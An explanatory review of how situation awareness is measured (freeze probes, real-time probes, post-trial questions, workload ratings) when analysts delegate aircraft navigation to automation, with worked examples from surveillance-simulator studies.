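# Situation awareness under high workload when operators delegate navigation to automation: measurement and findings

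## Situation awareness, workload and the delegation of navigation

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what it will do next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it since the 1980s, above all in aviation. When automation steers a vehicle and chooses its route, the person in charge can turn to other work. They may then follow events better than before, or stop following them.

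In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues describe a flight simulator scenario at Georgia Tech. An intelligence analyst with no pilot training sits in the cabin of an aircraft flying along a coast and has to identify armed enemy ships hiding among fishing boats and cargo ships. Each enemy ship has a weapon engagement zone around it, shown as a ring on the analyst's map, and the aircraft takes damage if it enters one. An automated pilot, which is software that accepts high-level commands, flies the aircraft through a search pattern, and the analyst can send it to a different point at any time.

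The analyst does not fly the aircraft, but the work depends on its flight path. In the task described in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), the analyst can get a radar identification of a ship just by resting the cursor on it. To learn the ship's class, the analyst needs the aircraft close enough to use a long-range camera. Learning whether the ship is a threat takes a high-resolution camera with a shorter range, so the aircraft has to fly close to ships that may be armed.

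Agbeyibor (2024) cites a shortage of personnel and the maturing of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft as reasons for the arrangement. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 journal article, describes a similar division of labour in crewed fighters, where a tactical autopilot would manoeuvre the aircraft while the pilot manages other combat tasks.

### The three levels of situation awareness

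Most of the field uses the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings "within a volume of time and space", understanding what they mean and projecting their status into the near future. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) set these out as three levels in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory.

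At the level of perception, the analyst has noticed the positions of four enemy ships on the map and that one has a large ring. Comprehension is understanding what this means for the mission, in this case that the high-resolution camera cannot reach the unclassified ship beside the large ring unless the aircraft passes through the danger zone. Projection is predicting that, because the ship with the large ring is moving north, in a minute or two its ring will lie across the leg that the automated pilot is about to fly.

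Each level of situation awareness builds on the one below, but improving one does not necessarily improve the next. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell in which people supervised four unmanned aircraft. Perception and comprehension were best when the automation acted unless the operator overruled it, but projection was not. A single question about how many ships are on the map would therefore leave out much of what Endsley meant by situation awareness.

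### Task load and workload

Task load is the set of demands that an experimenter imposes, and it is fixed before participants begin. In the Georgia Tech scenarios described in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), low task load meant ten ships and a square search pattern, while high task load meant twenty ships and a ladder-shaped pattern. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used a set of simplified piloting tasks from NASA and varied the load by scheduling either nine or eighteen primary events per trial.

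Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, describe workload as the burden an operator bears to achieve a particular level of performance, and they stress that it is not inherent in the task. Handling twenty ships may exhaust a new recruit but bore an experienced analyst. Operators who consider their workload excessive may also drop tasks or lower their standards, even when the demands are objectively low.

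The usual instrument for measuring workload is the questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. Operators rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, explains how the weighting works. Each participant sees every possible pair of the six dimensions, fifteen pairs in all, and picks the member of each pair that has more to do with workload as he or she understands it. The number of times a participant picks a dimension is its weight, so the weights run from 0 to 5 and add up to 15. With ratings r and weights w, the overall score is a weighted average:

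workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose an analyst rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 (weight 5), temporal demand at 70 (weight 4), effort at 60 (weight 3), frustration at 40 (weight 2), performance at 30 (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). The weighted score is 970 / 15, or about 65. A plain average of the same ratings would be about 48, because physical demand would count as much as mental demand. Many researchers use the plain average because it is simpler. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and the plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others.

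Hart and Staveland caution that absolute comparisons of workload ratings across different types of task are not generally meaningful, although people rank tasks by workload quite consistently. Hart adds that researchers are a long way from a usable "redline", a score above which workload is too high. "High workload" in an experiment is therefore best read as higher than in that experiment's other conditions.

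Delegating navigation gives the analyst one less task but does not necessarily reduce workload, because the analyst may have to watch the automated pilot instead. Hart points out that workload can be extremely high even in a vigilance task that seems undemanding, in which a person waits for rare events.

A workload rating also cannot replace a measure of situation awareness. In a survey of 550 articles that used or reviewed NASA-TLX, Hart found that workload and situation awareness were positively correlated in some studies, negatively correlated in others and uncorrelated in the rest. The relationship can vary because an analyst may maintain good awareness through constant effort, lose awareness because there is too much to take in, or have little to do and stop checking the map.

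### Awareness of what, and for what

Situation awareness is also distinct from good performance. In the Georgia Tech experiment, the aircraft took less damage when the automated pilot avoided enemy ships, yet under high task load fewer participants answered a question about the situation correctly. The software could keep the aircraft safe whether or not the analyst knew where the danger was. Participants also complained that the aircraft turned widely and sluggishly, so an analyst who saw exactly where a ring lay might still have failed to steer around it.

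Experimenters need to measure situation awareness separately from outcomes to avoid a circular argument. If they infer from a bad outcome that the operator had lost awareness, they cannot then use the loss of awareness to explain the outcome. They commonly ask the operator probe questions and score the answers against the true state of the simulation.

The analyst may know a great deal about the ships but very little about the automated pilot, including whether it is following the search pattern or turning away from a threat, and whether it can still find a safe path. In the simulator, the avoidance software occasionally failed to find a solution and gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on towards the enemy ring. Professional pilots also lose track of what their automation is doing. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Mumaw and others in which pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected changes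 in an automated aid's mode (the rule by which it was operating).

Projection requires both kinds of knowledge. To predict whether the aircraft will enter a ring, the analyst has to know where the ship is going and how the automated pilot will respond. A probe question about the number of enemy ships tests only knowledge of the surroundings.

### Delegation and the degree of automation

Operators who delegate navigation hand it to automation but remain responsible for the mission. Pilots already do this. Bender et al. (2025) distinguish the autopilot, which handles flying tasks such as holding a heading and an altitude, from the flight management system, which handles navigation and the aircraft's performance. The human's remaining job is supervision, which Chen and colleagues, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, divide into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening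 when necessary and learning from the result. Under full autonomy, the software makes every decision, and the operator can monitor it but cannot decide or act.

Researchers compare the many arrangements between manual control and full autonomy by their degree of automation, which is higher when the automation performs more of a task or takes on later stages of it. Parasuraman and others proposed four stages in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. For the decision stage, Chen and colleagues reproduce a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help (1) to one that ignores the human (10). Four ways of navigating the surveillance aircraft fit on this scale roughly as follows.

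| Way of navigating | What the automation does | What the analyst does | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering | Nothing | Chooses the path and steers | 1 |
| Flying to set waypoints | Steers from point to point | Chooses the points and keeps clear of threats | 1 for the route, though steering is automatic |
| Proposing a route for approval | Suggests a route and flies it after approval | Judges the suggestion | 5 |
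| Avoiding threats unasked | Changes course around threats by itself | Monitors and overrides if necessary | 6 to 7 |

Flying to waypoints shows why a single number is not enough to describe how much of navigation is automated. The automation fully handles the last stage, action, but the analyst still decides where the aircraft goes and must look at the map to do so. When the automation avoids threats without an instruction from the analyst, it takes over that decision too.

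Under management by consent, the automation waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. Olson and Sarter's survey of airline pilots, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that most preferred management by consent in normal circumstances but management by exception under time pressure and high workload. People thus tend to want more automation when they have the least attention to spare for checking it. Requiring consent does not guarantee awareness, however. In a later simulation by Olson and Sarter, pilots short of time often had difficulty detecting conflicts in a plan before they agreed to it.

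Authority over the route and responsibility for the outcome can also be assigned separately. In one Georgia Tech version, the automated pilot could refuse the analyst's waypoints without explanation, while the analyst alone was responsible for staying out of enemy rings. Participants disliked this version. Their clear favourite was the one in which they had authority over navigation and shared the job of avoiding threats with the automated pilot.

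### Bainbridge's irony and the question it raises

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens to human operators when designers automate most of their work. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including stepping in when something goes wrong. But operators who seldom do the work lose practice at it, and the monitoring that fills their time is exhausting. As automation becomes more reliable, their interventions become rarer and more crucial, so they need more training than before.

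The analyst in the surveillance aircraft has no flying skill to lose, but can lose track of where the aircraft is in relation to the ships. A person who chooses the waypoints has to keep track of this in order to choose them. Delegating navigation may free attention for that task, or it may remove the reason to do it.

Evidence suggests that manual control reduces situation awareness. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes an experiment by Hainley and others with thirteen subjects in a simulated lunar lander. Workload rose and situation awareness fell with each additional control loop, a quantity that the pilot had to keep correcting by hand. In busy periods, the pilots lost track of fuel, altitude and terrain. This suggests that handing over control should help most when task load is high.

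The lander result does not transfer directly to the analyst, who never steers by hand. Correcting a spacecraft's motion takes attention away from the terrain, whereas keeping an aircraft out of enemy rings requires the operator to know where the rings are. Automating the avoidance saves effort but also gives the operator less reason to check the rings. A busy analyst will probably spend the saved effort on classifying ships and may stop monitoring whatever the automated pilot seems to be handling, which is the beginning of what researchers call being out of the loop. If so, awareness should fall most under high task load, the opposite of what the lander experiment suggests. In the Georgia Tech simulator, awareness under high task load was lower when the automated pilot avoided threats unasked than when the analyst had to steer around them by waypoint. Agbeyibor and colleagues report that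 it was highest when the automated pilot proposed changes to the search pattern and the analyst had to accept or reject them.

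## How probe questions measure situation awareness

Experimenters put probe questions to operators in three main ways. They can pause the simulation and hide the displays, so that the operator must have the situation in mind at that moment to answer well. They can ask while the task runs with the displays in view, in which case knowing where to look is enough. Or they can wait until the scenario is over, when the operator must have noticed the relevant information and still remember it.

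### Freeze probes

The standard freeze-probe method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. She gives instructions for using it in a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995).

To work out what the operator needs to know, the experimenter can first do a goal-directed task analysis, which lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. One goal of the analyst in the surveillance aircraft is to classify every ship without taking damage. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the aircraft can approach a particular ship now, and from which side. That decision depends on the ship's position, the size and movement of the enemy rings nearby and the point the automated pilot is flying to. Each of these can become a question.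 Endsley includes system status among the things an operator needs to know, so a full set of questions for this aircraft would cover the automated pilot as well as the ships.

The list of possible questions can be long. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* used a list of 91 for its simplified piloting tasks. In Garland and Endsley's volume, Collier and Follesø describe how they adapted SAGAT to nuclear control rooms. Their list had 105 questions, which covered the past, present and future of each of 35 plant readings. No pause is long enough to ask them all, so experimenters draw a random sample each time. The piloting study drew 18 questions per pause, six for each level of awareness, and Collier and Follesø drew 12.

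Endsley advises against asking only about what matters most at the moment of the pause, partly because such questions would show participants where to look when the simulation resumes. Operators may also be unaware of what makes a question important, such as an aircraft that has just appeared. She gives a similar warning to researchers interested in a single topic. Participants who expect questions about enemy rings, for example, will watch the rings, and their higher scores may come at the expense of their awareness of everything else. She recommends mixing the questions of interest with a random selection of others.

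The timing of the pauses should be unpredictable too. When experimenters in earlier studies tied pauses to particular events or times, participants worked out when they were coming and could prepare. Endsley's informal rule is to have no pause in the first three to five minutes, while the operator is still building a picture of the situation, or within a minute of another pause. The piloting study divided a 24-minute simulation into twelve stretches of random length between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes. Participants could not predict the pauses, although the first came earlier than Endsley's rule allows.

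When the simulation stops, the displays go blank and the participant answers from memory. Endsley tells experimenters to encourage guessing, because operators also rely on experience and default assumptions in real work. Participants may skip a question, but a skipped question counts as wrong. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, whether or not the participant has finished. Two-minute pauses caused no difficulty in her studies, and participants could still recall the situation after five minutes.

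The experimenter scores the answers by comparing them with the computer's record of the simulation at the moment it stopped. If the record does not contain the correct answer, as may happen with questions about meaning or the future, an expert observer with access to all the information supplies it. Numerical answers count as correct if they fall within a tolerance band. Endsley suggests that an error of 10 miles per hour might be acceptable for an aircraft's groundspeed.

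She also tells experimenters to present the questions as secondary to the task. The piloting study deliberately departed from this advice to get a wide range of scores, paying participants for each correct answer and doubling the payment on some trials. People with money at stake may keep track of more than they would at work, so the average score in such a study is a poor measure of how much operators normally know.

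### Real-time probes

The Situation-Present Assessment Method (SPAM) of Durso, Hackworth and colleagues leaves the displays visible while operators answer questions. One reason, given in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (1999), is that an air traffic controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if he or she can find it on the screen at once. Because operators can look up the answers, most answers are right, and the main score is the time taken to give them.

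Durso and others had tried probe questions on chess players in a pilot study in Garland and Endsley's volume. An expert, an intermediate player and a novice watched a game on a projected board and answered questions such as which piece the white bishop was attacking. Accuracy was high for all three and did not distinguish them, but the expert answered fastest and the novice slowest. With one player at each level, the differences may have had causes other than skill, but the result explains the choice of response time as the score.

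In the 1999 experiment, twelve air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic. From time to time, the experimenter called a controller's telephone line. Once the controller answered, the experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft had the lower altitude, and started a timer. The controllers took almost 10 seconds to answer the line and about 4 more to answer the question. They could see their screens throughout and still had aircraft to direct.

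Dao, Brandt and colleagues, in *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, used a touch screen to question airline pilots during simulated flights of about 80 minutes. A prompt appeared every three minutes, and the pilot pressed a button when ready for a question. The flight continued during the questions, and pilots could consult their displays. On average, pilots accepted the prompt after 4.7 seconds, answered after another 15.4 seconds and were right 81 percent of the time. The pilots took much longer to answer than the controllers did, but the pilots had to read the questions themselves, and some questions offered several choices. Raw response times are therefore comparable only within an experiment, among questions of similar length and difficulty.

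The prompt is meant to separate workload from awareness. A busy operator takes longer to accept it, so this delay serves as a rough measure of workload, and the timer for the question starts only afterwards. Without the prompt, an operator who knew the situation well but was in the middle of a radio call would appear unaware of it. In *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, Strybel, Vu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the delay and NASA-TLX scores among thirteen pilots, which means the two measures shared only about a tenth of their variation.

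When task load is high, operators who can choose when to take a question may put off the prompt until they are less busy, so they answer in a calmer moment than the experimenter picked. In Dao and colleagues' study, prompts and questions expired after one minute, and pilots let this happen 9 percent of the time, presumably because they were too busy. Expired questions have no response time, so the average response time leaves out some of the busiest moments.

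A few answers always take very long, so researchers usually take logarithms of response times to keep those answers from dominating the average. They should also look at accuracy, since an operator can be quick and wrong, although the pilots in Dao and colleagues' study were quicker when they were right (14.9 seconds) than when they were wrong (18.1 seconds). Response times in that study were more sensitive than accuracy to who was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of other traffic. Pilots took about 14 seconds to answer when they had most of this responsibility themselves and about 17 seconds when software did. Accuracy in the same two conditions was 84 percent and 79 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

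SPAM questions also tend to be worded differently. Strybel and colleagues explain that a SAGAT question might ask for the altitude of a named aircraft, whereas a SPAM question would ask which of two aircraft is higher. The comparison is thought to be closer to how controllers picture traffic. A similar question for the surveillance analyst would ask which of two enemy ships is closer to the aircraft.

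Pausing the simulation and hiding the displays are separate choices. In an earlier experiment that Dao and colleagues describe, the experimenters stopped the scenario before questioning the pilots but left the displays on.

### Post-trial questions

The simplest procedure is to ask questions after the scenario has ended, which does not interrupt the task or require special programming. Agbeyibor and colleagues did this in the Georgia Tech simulator, with one question per scenario. After one scenario, for example, participants typed how many purple targets had appeared, and they passed if their answer was within one of the true number.

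A wrong answer to a question asked after the scenario ends is hard to interpret. The analyst may never have noticed the fourth enemy ship, or may have noticed it, steered around it and forgotten it. A right answer is also ambiguous, because the analyst may have found the ship only in the last half-minute, after flying past it unaware. Because the question covers the whole scenario, it cannot show what the analyst knew when making a given decision. Projection is especially hard to test this way because there are no future events left to predict.

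Asking participants to recall whatever they can can also give a misleading measure of situation awareness. Durso and others had their chess players describe each game afterwards. The expert said very little and summarized long stretches of play in general terms, while the novice recalled several individual moves. Counting remembered details would have made the novice look more aware than the expert.

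Repeating a post-trial question can also change what participants pay attention to. Those who were just asked how many enemy ships appeared will probably count them in the next scenario. The experimenter can change the question each time, but then scores from different scenarios no longer measure the same knowledge.

### A question for each level of awareness

Suppose the surveillance simulation pauses with four enemy ships on the map. One has a ring with a radius of 8 km. This ship is 9 km south of the aircraft's next leg and is moving straight north towards it at 0.75 km per minute. An unclassified ship lies 2 km from it, and the high-resolution camera has a range of 5 km. The experimenter could ask one question for each level, as follows.

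| Level | Question | Answer format | Correct answer | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many enemy ships are on the map? | A number, accepted within one | 3, 4 or 5 | About 0.3 |
| Comprehension | Which of these four unclassified ships is out of the high-resolution camera's reach unless the aircraft enters a ring? | One of four ships | The ship 2 km from the enemy | 0.25 |
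| Projection | If all ships hold their course and speed, will an enemy ring lie across the next leg in two minutes? | Yes or no | Yes | 0.5 |

Scoring the perception question requires only a count from the simulator's record. Accepting answers within one of the true number allows for small slips but also makes guessing easier. Someone who picks a number from 0 to 9 at random will be right three times in ten.

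The experimenter has to use geometry to work out the correct answer to the comprehension question. The safest place to photograph the unclassified ship is on the side farthest from the enemy. At the limit of the camera's range, the aircraft would be 2 + 5 = 7 km from the enemy ship, which is still inside the 8 km ring. A ship 4 km from the enemy would be within reach, because the aircraft could photograph it while staying 9 km from the enemy. In general, a ship is out of reach if its distance from the enemy plus the camera's range is less than the radius of the ring.

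The answer to the projection question follows from the enemy ship's speed. In two minutes the ship will travel 1.5 km and be 7.5 km from the leg, so its ring will extend 0.5 km beyond the leg. The experimenter should calculate the answer from the state of the simulation at the pause rather than wait to see what happens, because the question itself may prompt the analyst to change the route.

If the map stays visible, as in SPAM, almost anyone can count four ships, so the experimenter learns more from how long the answer takes than from whether it is correct. A quick correct answer to the projection question suggests that the analyst had already thought about where the ring was going. If the questions were asked after the scenario, the perception question would have to be about the total number of enemy ships that had appeared, and the other two questions would not refer to a decision the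 analyst still had to make.

Projection questions about the automated pilot are harder to write. If the automated pilot avoids enemy rings by itself, the answer to "Will the aircraft be inside an enemy ring in two minutes?" will nearly always be no. Analysts who had not looked at the map for ten minutes could score close to 100 percent by trusting the software. Analysts who have to steer by waypoint need to know where the rings are to answer the same question. Scores could therefore rise with automation even though the analysts knew less. Asking which way the aircraft will turn at the next ring would be a better test.

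Collier and Follesø deal with lopsided answers by scoring the two kinds of error separately. If a plant reading has drifted and the operator reports it, the answer is a hit. If the operator reports a drift that has not occurred, it is a false alarm. They combine the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into an index known as A′. When H is at least as large as F, the usual formula is:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

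An operator who reports a drift 90 percent of the time, whether or not the reading is drifting, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.9. This gives an A′ of 0.5, the value for no knowledge. An operator with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 has an A′ of about 0.88, and a perfect operator has an A′ of 1.

### Correcting for guessing

Because the chance of guessing right depends on the format, a score of 70 percent can represent very different amounts of knowledge. The usual correction assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the person knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, the expected proportion correct is

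p = k + (1 − k)g

and solving for k gives

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 0.7 corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers on yes-or-no questions, since (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4, and 60% on questions with four options. For the ship count with its tolerance band, where the chance of guessing correctly (g) is about 0.3, the same score corresponds to knowing 57%.

The correction for guessing matters most when an experiment uses different question formats in different conditions. Two groups with equal knowledge can have quite different raw scores if one answers yes-or-no questions and the other types in numbers. When the format is the same throughout, the correction enlarges the differences between conditions without changing their ranking. For yes-or-no questions, it turns a raw difference of 10 percentage points into 20, but it also doubles the random error, so the difference is no easier to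 detect.

A score corrected for guessing is best treated as a rough conversion of the raw score, because operators rarely guess blindly. An analyst who is unsure of the number of enemy ships may still know that there are more than two, and will guess better than chance. A person with a false belief may do worse than chance and get a negative corrected score.

Probe questions can also discourage guessing by offering a "No idea" option. In a Belgian study in Garland and Endsley's volume, Uytterhoeven and others compared two versions of a monitoring system for a nuclear power plant, one of which filtered out irrelevant alarms. They told operators to choose "No idea" when they did not know the answer, then scored how often operators thought they knew and how often they were right. With filtered alarms, the first score rose from 81 to 86 percent and the second from 64 to 68 percent, but the improvement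 was not statistically significant. In some comparisons the first score rose more than the second, which the researchers took as a sign that operators overestimated their awareness. Ordinary SAGAT scoring would not show this. However, cautious people will choose "No idea" where bolder people guess and are sometimes right.

### How many questions a score needs

Even with well-written questions, luck plays a part in which ones a person happens to get and when. If a person's true pass rate is p and the experimenter asks n independent questions, the standard deviation of the person's score is

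√[p(1 − p) / n]

For a true pass rate of 0.7, this is about 0.46 with one question, 0.13 with twelve and 0.07 with 48.

A single question yields a score of only 0 or 1, which gives very little information about the individual. If one analyst has a true pass rate of 0.7 and another has 0.5, and each answers one question, the more aware analyst will score higher 35 percent of the time, score lower 15 percent of the time, and tie the other 50 percent. With twelve questions, the analyst with the 0.7 pass rate will get between seven and ten right about four times in five. That is enough to distinguish a very aware person from a very unaware one, but not to distinguish people with similar levels of awareness.

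Averaging over people reduces the error in the same way. If thirty people with a pass rate of 0.7 answer one question each, the standard deviation of the group's score is about 0.08. An experimenter can therefore compare groups using one question per person, but the comparison covers only the subject of that question. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per question in each condition are adequate when the same people take part in all conditions.

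The formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers from the same pause are correlated. If the analyst was looking out of the window when the simulation stopped, all the answers from that pause will be less accurate. If there are four questions per pause and the correlation between answers from the same pause is 0.2, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6. The 48 questions then give only as much precision as 30 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 0.08 instead of 0.07. Spreading the same number of questions over more pauses gives a more precise score but interrupts the task more often.

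### A worked example with 48 questions per person

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, used SAGAT in a computer game that extends the Georgia Tech surveillance task. Each participant directed one aircraft with mouse clicks while an AI teammate that followed fixed rules flew another. Together they had four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as possible, and an aircraft lost health while within range of a hostile weapon. Participants could let the teammate set its own priorities, tell it what to look for and where, or send it to a specific point.

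The researchers wanted to know how best to introduce people to such a teammate. They divided 60 participants into three equal groups. One read a six-page document about how the teammate planned its path, how it made decisions, and its strengths and weaknesses. Another flew a practice round with the teammate. The control group learned only that the teammate would help with the search and how to give it commands.

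All participants then played four rounds. The game paused three times in each round, at one-minute intervals, and participants received four questions at each pause, for a total of 48 per person. Topics included where the two aircraft were on the map and how much health each had left. Situation awareness scores were similar in the three groups, but participants who had read the document or flown the practice round were more likely to send the teammate to identify weapons, which was the dangerous part of the work and for which its aircraft was better protected.

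Similar scores do not rule out a modest difference in awareness. Suppose that true pass rates average about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between people. Combined with the sampling error of 0.07, this gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the difference between two groups of twenty has a standard error of about 0.04. An experiment of this size would probably miss a true difference of five percentage points, but would detect one of eleven points about four times in five.

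The subject of the questions may matter more. Questions about position and health test perception, since a participant can read both off the screen without understanding the teammate. The document explained how the teammate chose its targets, which should help mainly with predicting where it would go next. Bowers and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge separately, with a three-question quiz about imaginary situations. One question was whether the teammate would fly to a single nearby target or to a distant cluster. In the control group 45 percent answered correctly, compared with 60 percent of those who had read the document. Corrected for guessing between two options, the scores are −0.10 and 0.20. With twenty people per group, even the higher score is compatible with guessing. The groups' overall quiz scores did not differ significantly.

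The timing of the pauses also makes the awareness scores harder to interpret. The pauses came every minute, so after about one round participants could anticipate them and check the health figures and the positions of both aircraft just beforehand. Endsley's rule of thumb would have allowed no pause before the third minute of a four-minute round. All three groups had the same schedule, so it did not favour any of them, but it may have raised everyone's scores and hidden a difference between the groups. Random intervals, as in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, would have made such preparation harder without reducing the number of questions.

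## What a probe score does and does not show

A correct answer to a probe question suggests, but does not prove, that the operator already knew the answer. The analyst in the surveillance aircraft may have known that an enemy ring was moving towards the next leg, or may have worked it out after hearing the question, found it on the map or guessed. A wrong answer may mean that the operator had known the answer but forgot it.

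Such errors have little effect on a comparison between conditions if they are equally common in each. But if they become more common as task load or automation increases, they can create an apparent drop in awareness or hide a real one.

### Memory and knowing where to look

*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists six problems with freeze probes. One is that the probes rely on what operators remember and can explicitly recall. An analyst who checks the map for each decision could direct the aircraft sensibly and still score badly on a probe given with the screen blank.

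Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled earlier studies of SAGAT and SPAM and found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. If freeze probes were mainly memory tests, people with better working memory should score higher. However, this does not show that operators memorise everything they use, because people with excellent memories also leave information on the screen when they can look it up.

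Short pauses limit how much the answers depend on memory. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* used only six questions per level because a longer pause might have brought in long-term memory.

Knowing where to look is good enough only if the operator has time to look. Suppose the analyst needs 15 seconds to find a ring on the map and work out where it is going, which is about as long as the airline pilots in Dao and colleagues' study took to answer a question. An aircraft flying at 180 km/h covers 750 metres in that time. If the ring is 5 km ahead, looking it up is nearly as good as already knowing. If the automated pilot fails 500 metres from the ring, the aircraft will be inside before the analyst has the answer. Freeze probes are therefore more informative about readiness for a sudden takeover, while real-time probes are more informative about the ordinary work of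 choosing where to go next.

### Extra work and postponed answers

Real-time probes such as SPAM rely less on memory but give the operator another task. Endsley found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, whereas none of the 11 studies that examined SAGAT's effects found such harm.

If real-time questions were harmless, 15 studies with one test each would produce about one false alarm at the usual 5 percent threshold, so six positive results are hard to dismiss. The 11 null results for SAGAT are less conclusive because most studies in this field are small. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that a study with 24 participants, the median in their sample, has a 41 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation. If each of the 11 studies had the same chance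 of detecting interference, the probability that all would miss it would be 0.59¹¹, or 0.3 percent. If the interference were slight and each study had only a 10 percent chance of detecting it, that probability would be 0.9¹¹, or 31 percent. The null results therefore count against strong interference but not against a slight effect.

Other evidence is mixed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, mentions a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT, and experiments in which participants complained that freezes disrupted their work. People can find an interruption annoying and still perform as well as before.

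Endsley also objects that operators can postpone a real-time question until they are less busy. Suppose the analyst would answer 80 percent of questions correctly in calm moments and 50 percent in busy ones, and is busy for a fraction b of the time. The true average is

0.8 − 0.3b

If the analyst postpones half of the questions that arrive in busy moments until things are calm, the measured average is

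0.8 − 0.15b

When high task load raises the busy share from 10 to 50 percent, the true average falls from 77 to 65 percent. Because of postponement, the measured average falls only half as much, from 78.5 to 72.5 percent.

Questions that the analyst answers at once may have the opposite effect, because they take attention away from the ships when the analyst has least to spare. The net bias could be in either direction. Experimenters who use real-time probes should therefore report how long operators took to accept questions and how many they skipped in each condition. They should also run some scenarios without questions to see whether performance improves.

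Response times are also hard to interpret. SPAM gives a separate prompt before each question, but Endsley still found that its scores correlated with workload. Operators may answer more slowly under high task load partly because of the load itself, even if they know just as much.

### Questions as cues

Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation to ask questions may disturb the awareness the experimenter wants to measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises their argument as being that a question can prompt people to recall things they would not otherwise have been thinking about, and can change their view of what is relevant. Drawing questions at random from a long list makes it harder for participants to prepare, but each question is still a cue. Endsley's evidence that these stops do not harm performance does not rule out the problem, because awareness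 could change without affecting performance.

In a study of delegation, questions that direct operators' attention probably make a drop in awareness harder to find. An analyst who steers by waypoint already has to watch the enemy rings, so a question about them changes little. An analyst who has left avoidance to the automated pilot may start checking the rings after the first such question, and awareness under the two arrangements will then look more similar than it would have without the questions. Comparing answers at the first pause with answers at later pauses would help to reveal this effect. Some designers deliberately ask questions to keep operators engaged.

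### Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

Endsley, who devised SAGAT, compared it with SPAM partly on sensitivity. She defined this as the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. Sensitivity was 85.5 percent for SAGAT, across 152 studies, and 64 percent for SPAM. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94 percent in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with pauses during the scenario, a separate analysis for each level or question, and enough participants. Some of the other studies asked questions only at the end, paused only once or twice, or combined all the answers into one score.

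This definition of sensitivity assumes that the predicted difference exists. In Bowers and colleagues' experiment, reading a document about an AI teammate did not raise SAGAT scores. If theory had predicted an improvement, this result would count against SAGAT, even though the document may not have helped. A method that always showed a difference, whether or not one existed, would have a sensitivity of 100 percent.

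Bakdash and colleagues point out that a study counted as a success if at least one of its results was significant. Analysing each question separately gives a study more chances to succeed. If awareness did not differ at all, twelve independent tests at the 5 percent threshold would still have a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one false positive. The extra chances may account for part of the increase from 85.5 to 94 percent, although larger samples should also have helped.

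Many researchers carried out the studies that Endsley pooled, so the evidence for SAGAT does not come only from its inventor's experiments. But she set the rules for what counted as a success, and those rules favour any method that researchers tend to analyse question by question. The comparison gives some reason to prefer freeze probes in a simulator, where pausing is harmless, but the gap of more than 20 percentage points is not a reliable estimate of how much better they are.

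There is little evidence on the reliability, or consistency, of probe scores. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice but found no reliability evidence for real-time probes. For SAGAT, it cites a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, an index of how well a test's questions agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers often look for at least 0.7. A low alpha can occur without any fault in the test, because an analyst may know a great deal about the ships and nothing about the automated pilot. But it makes a single total score hard to interpret, which is a reason to report the levels separately.

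### Do people with higher scores perform better?

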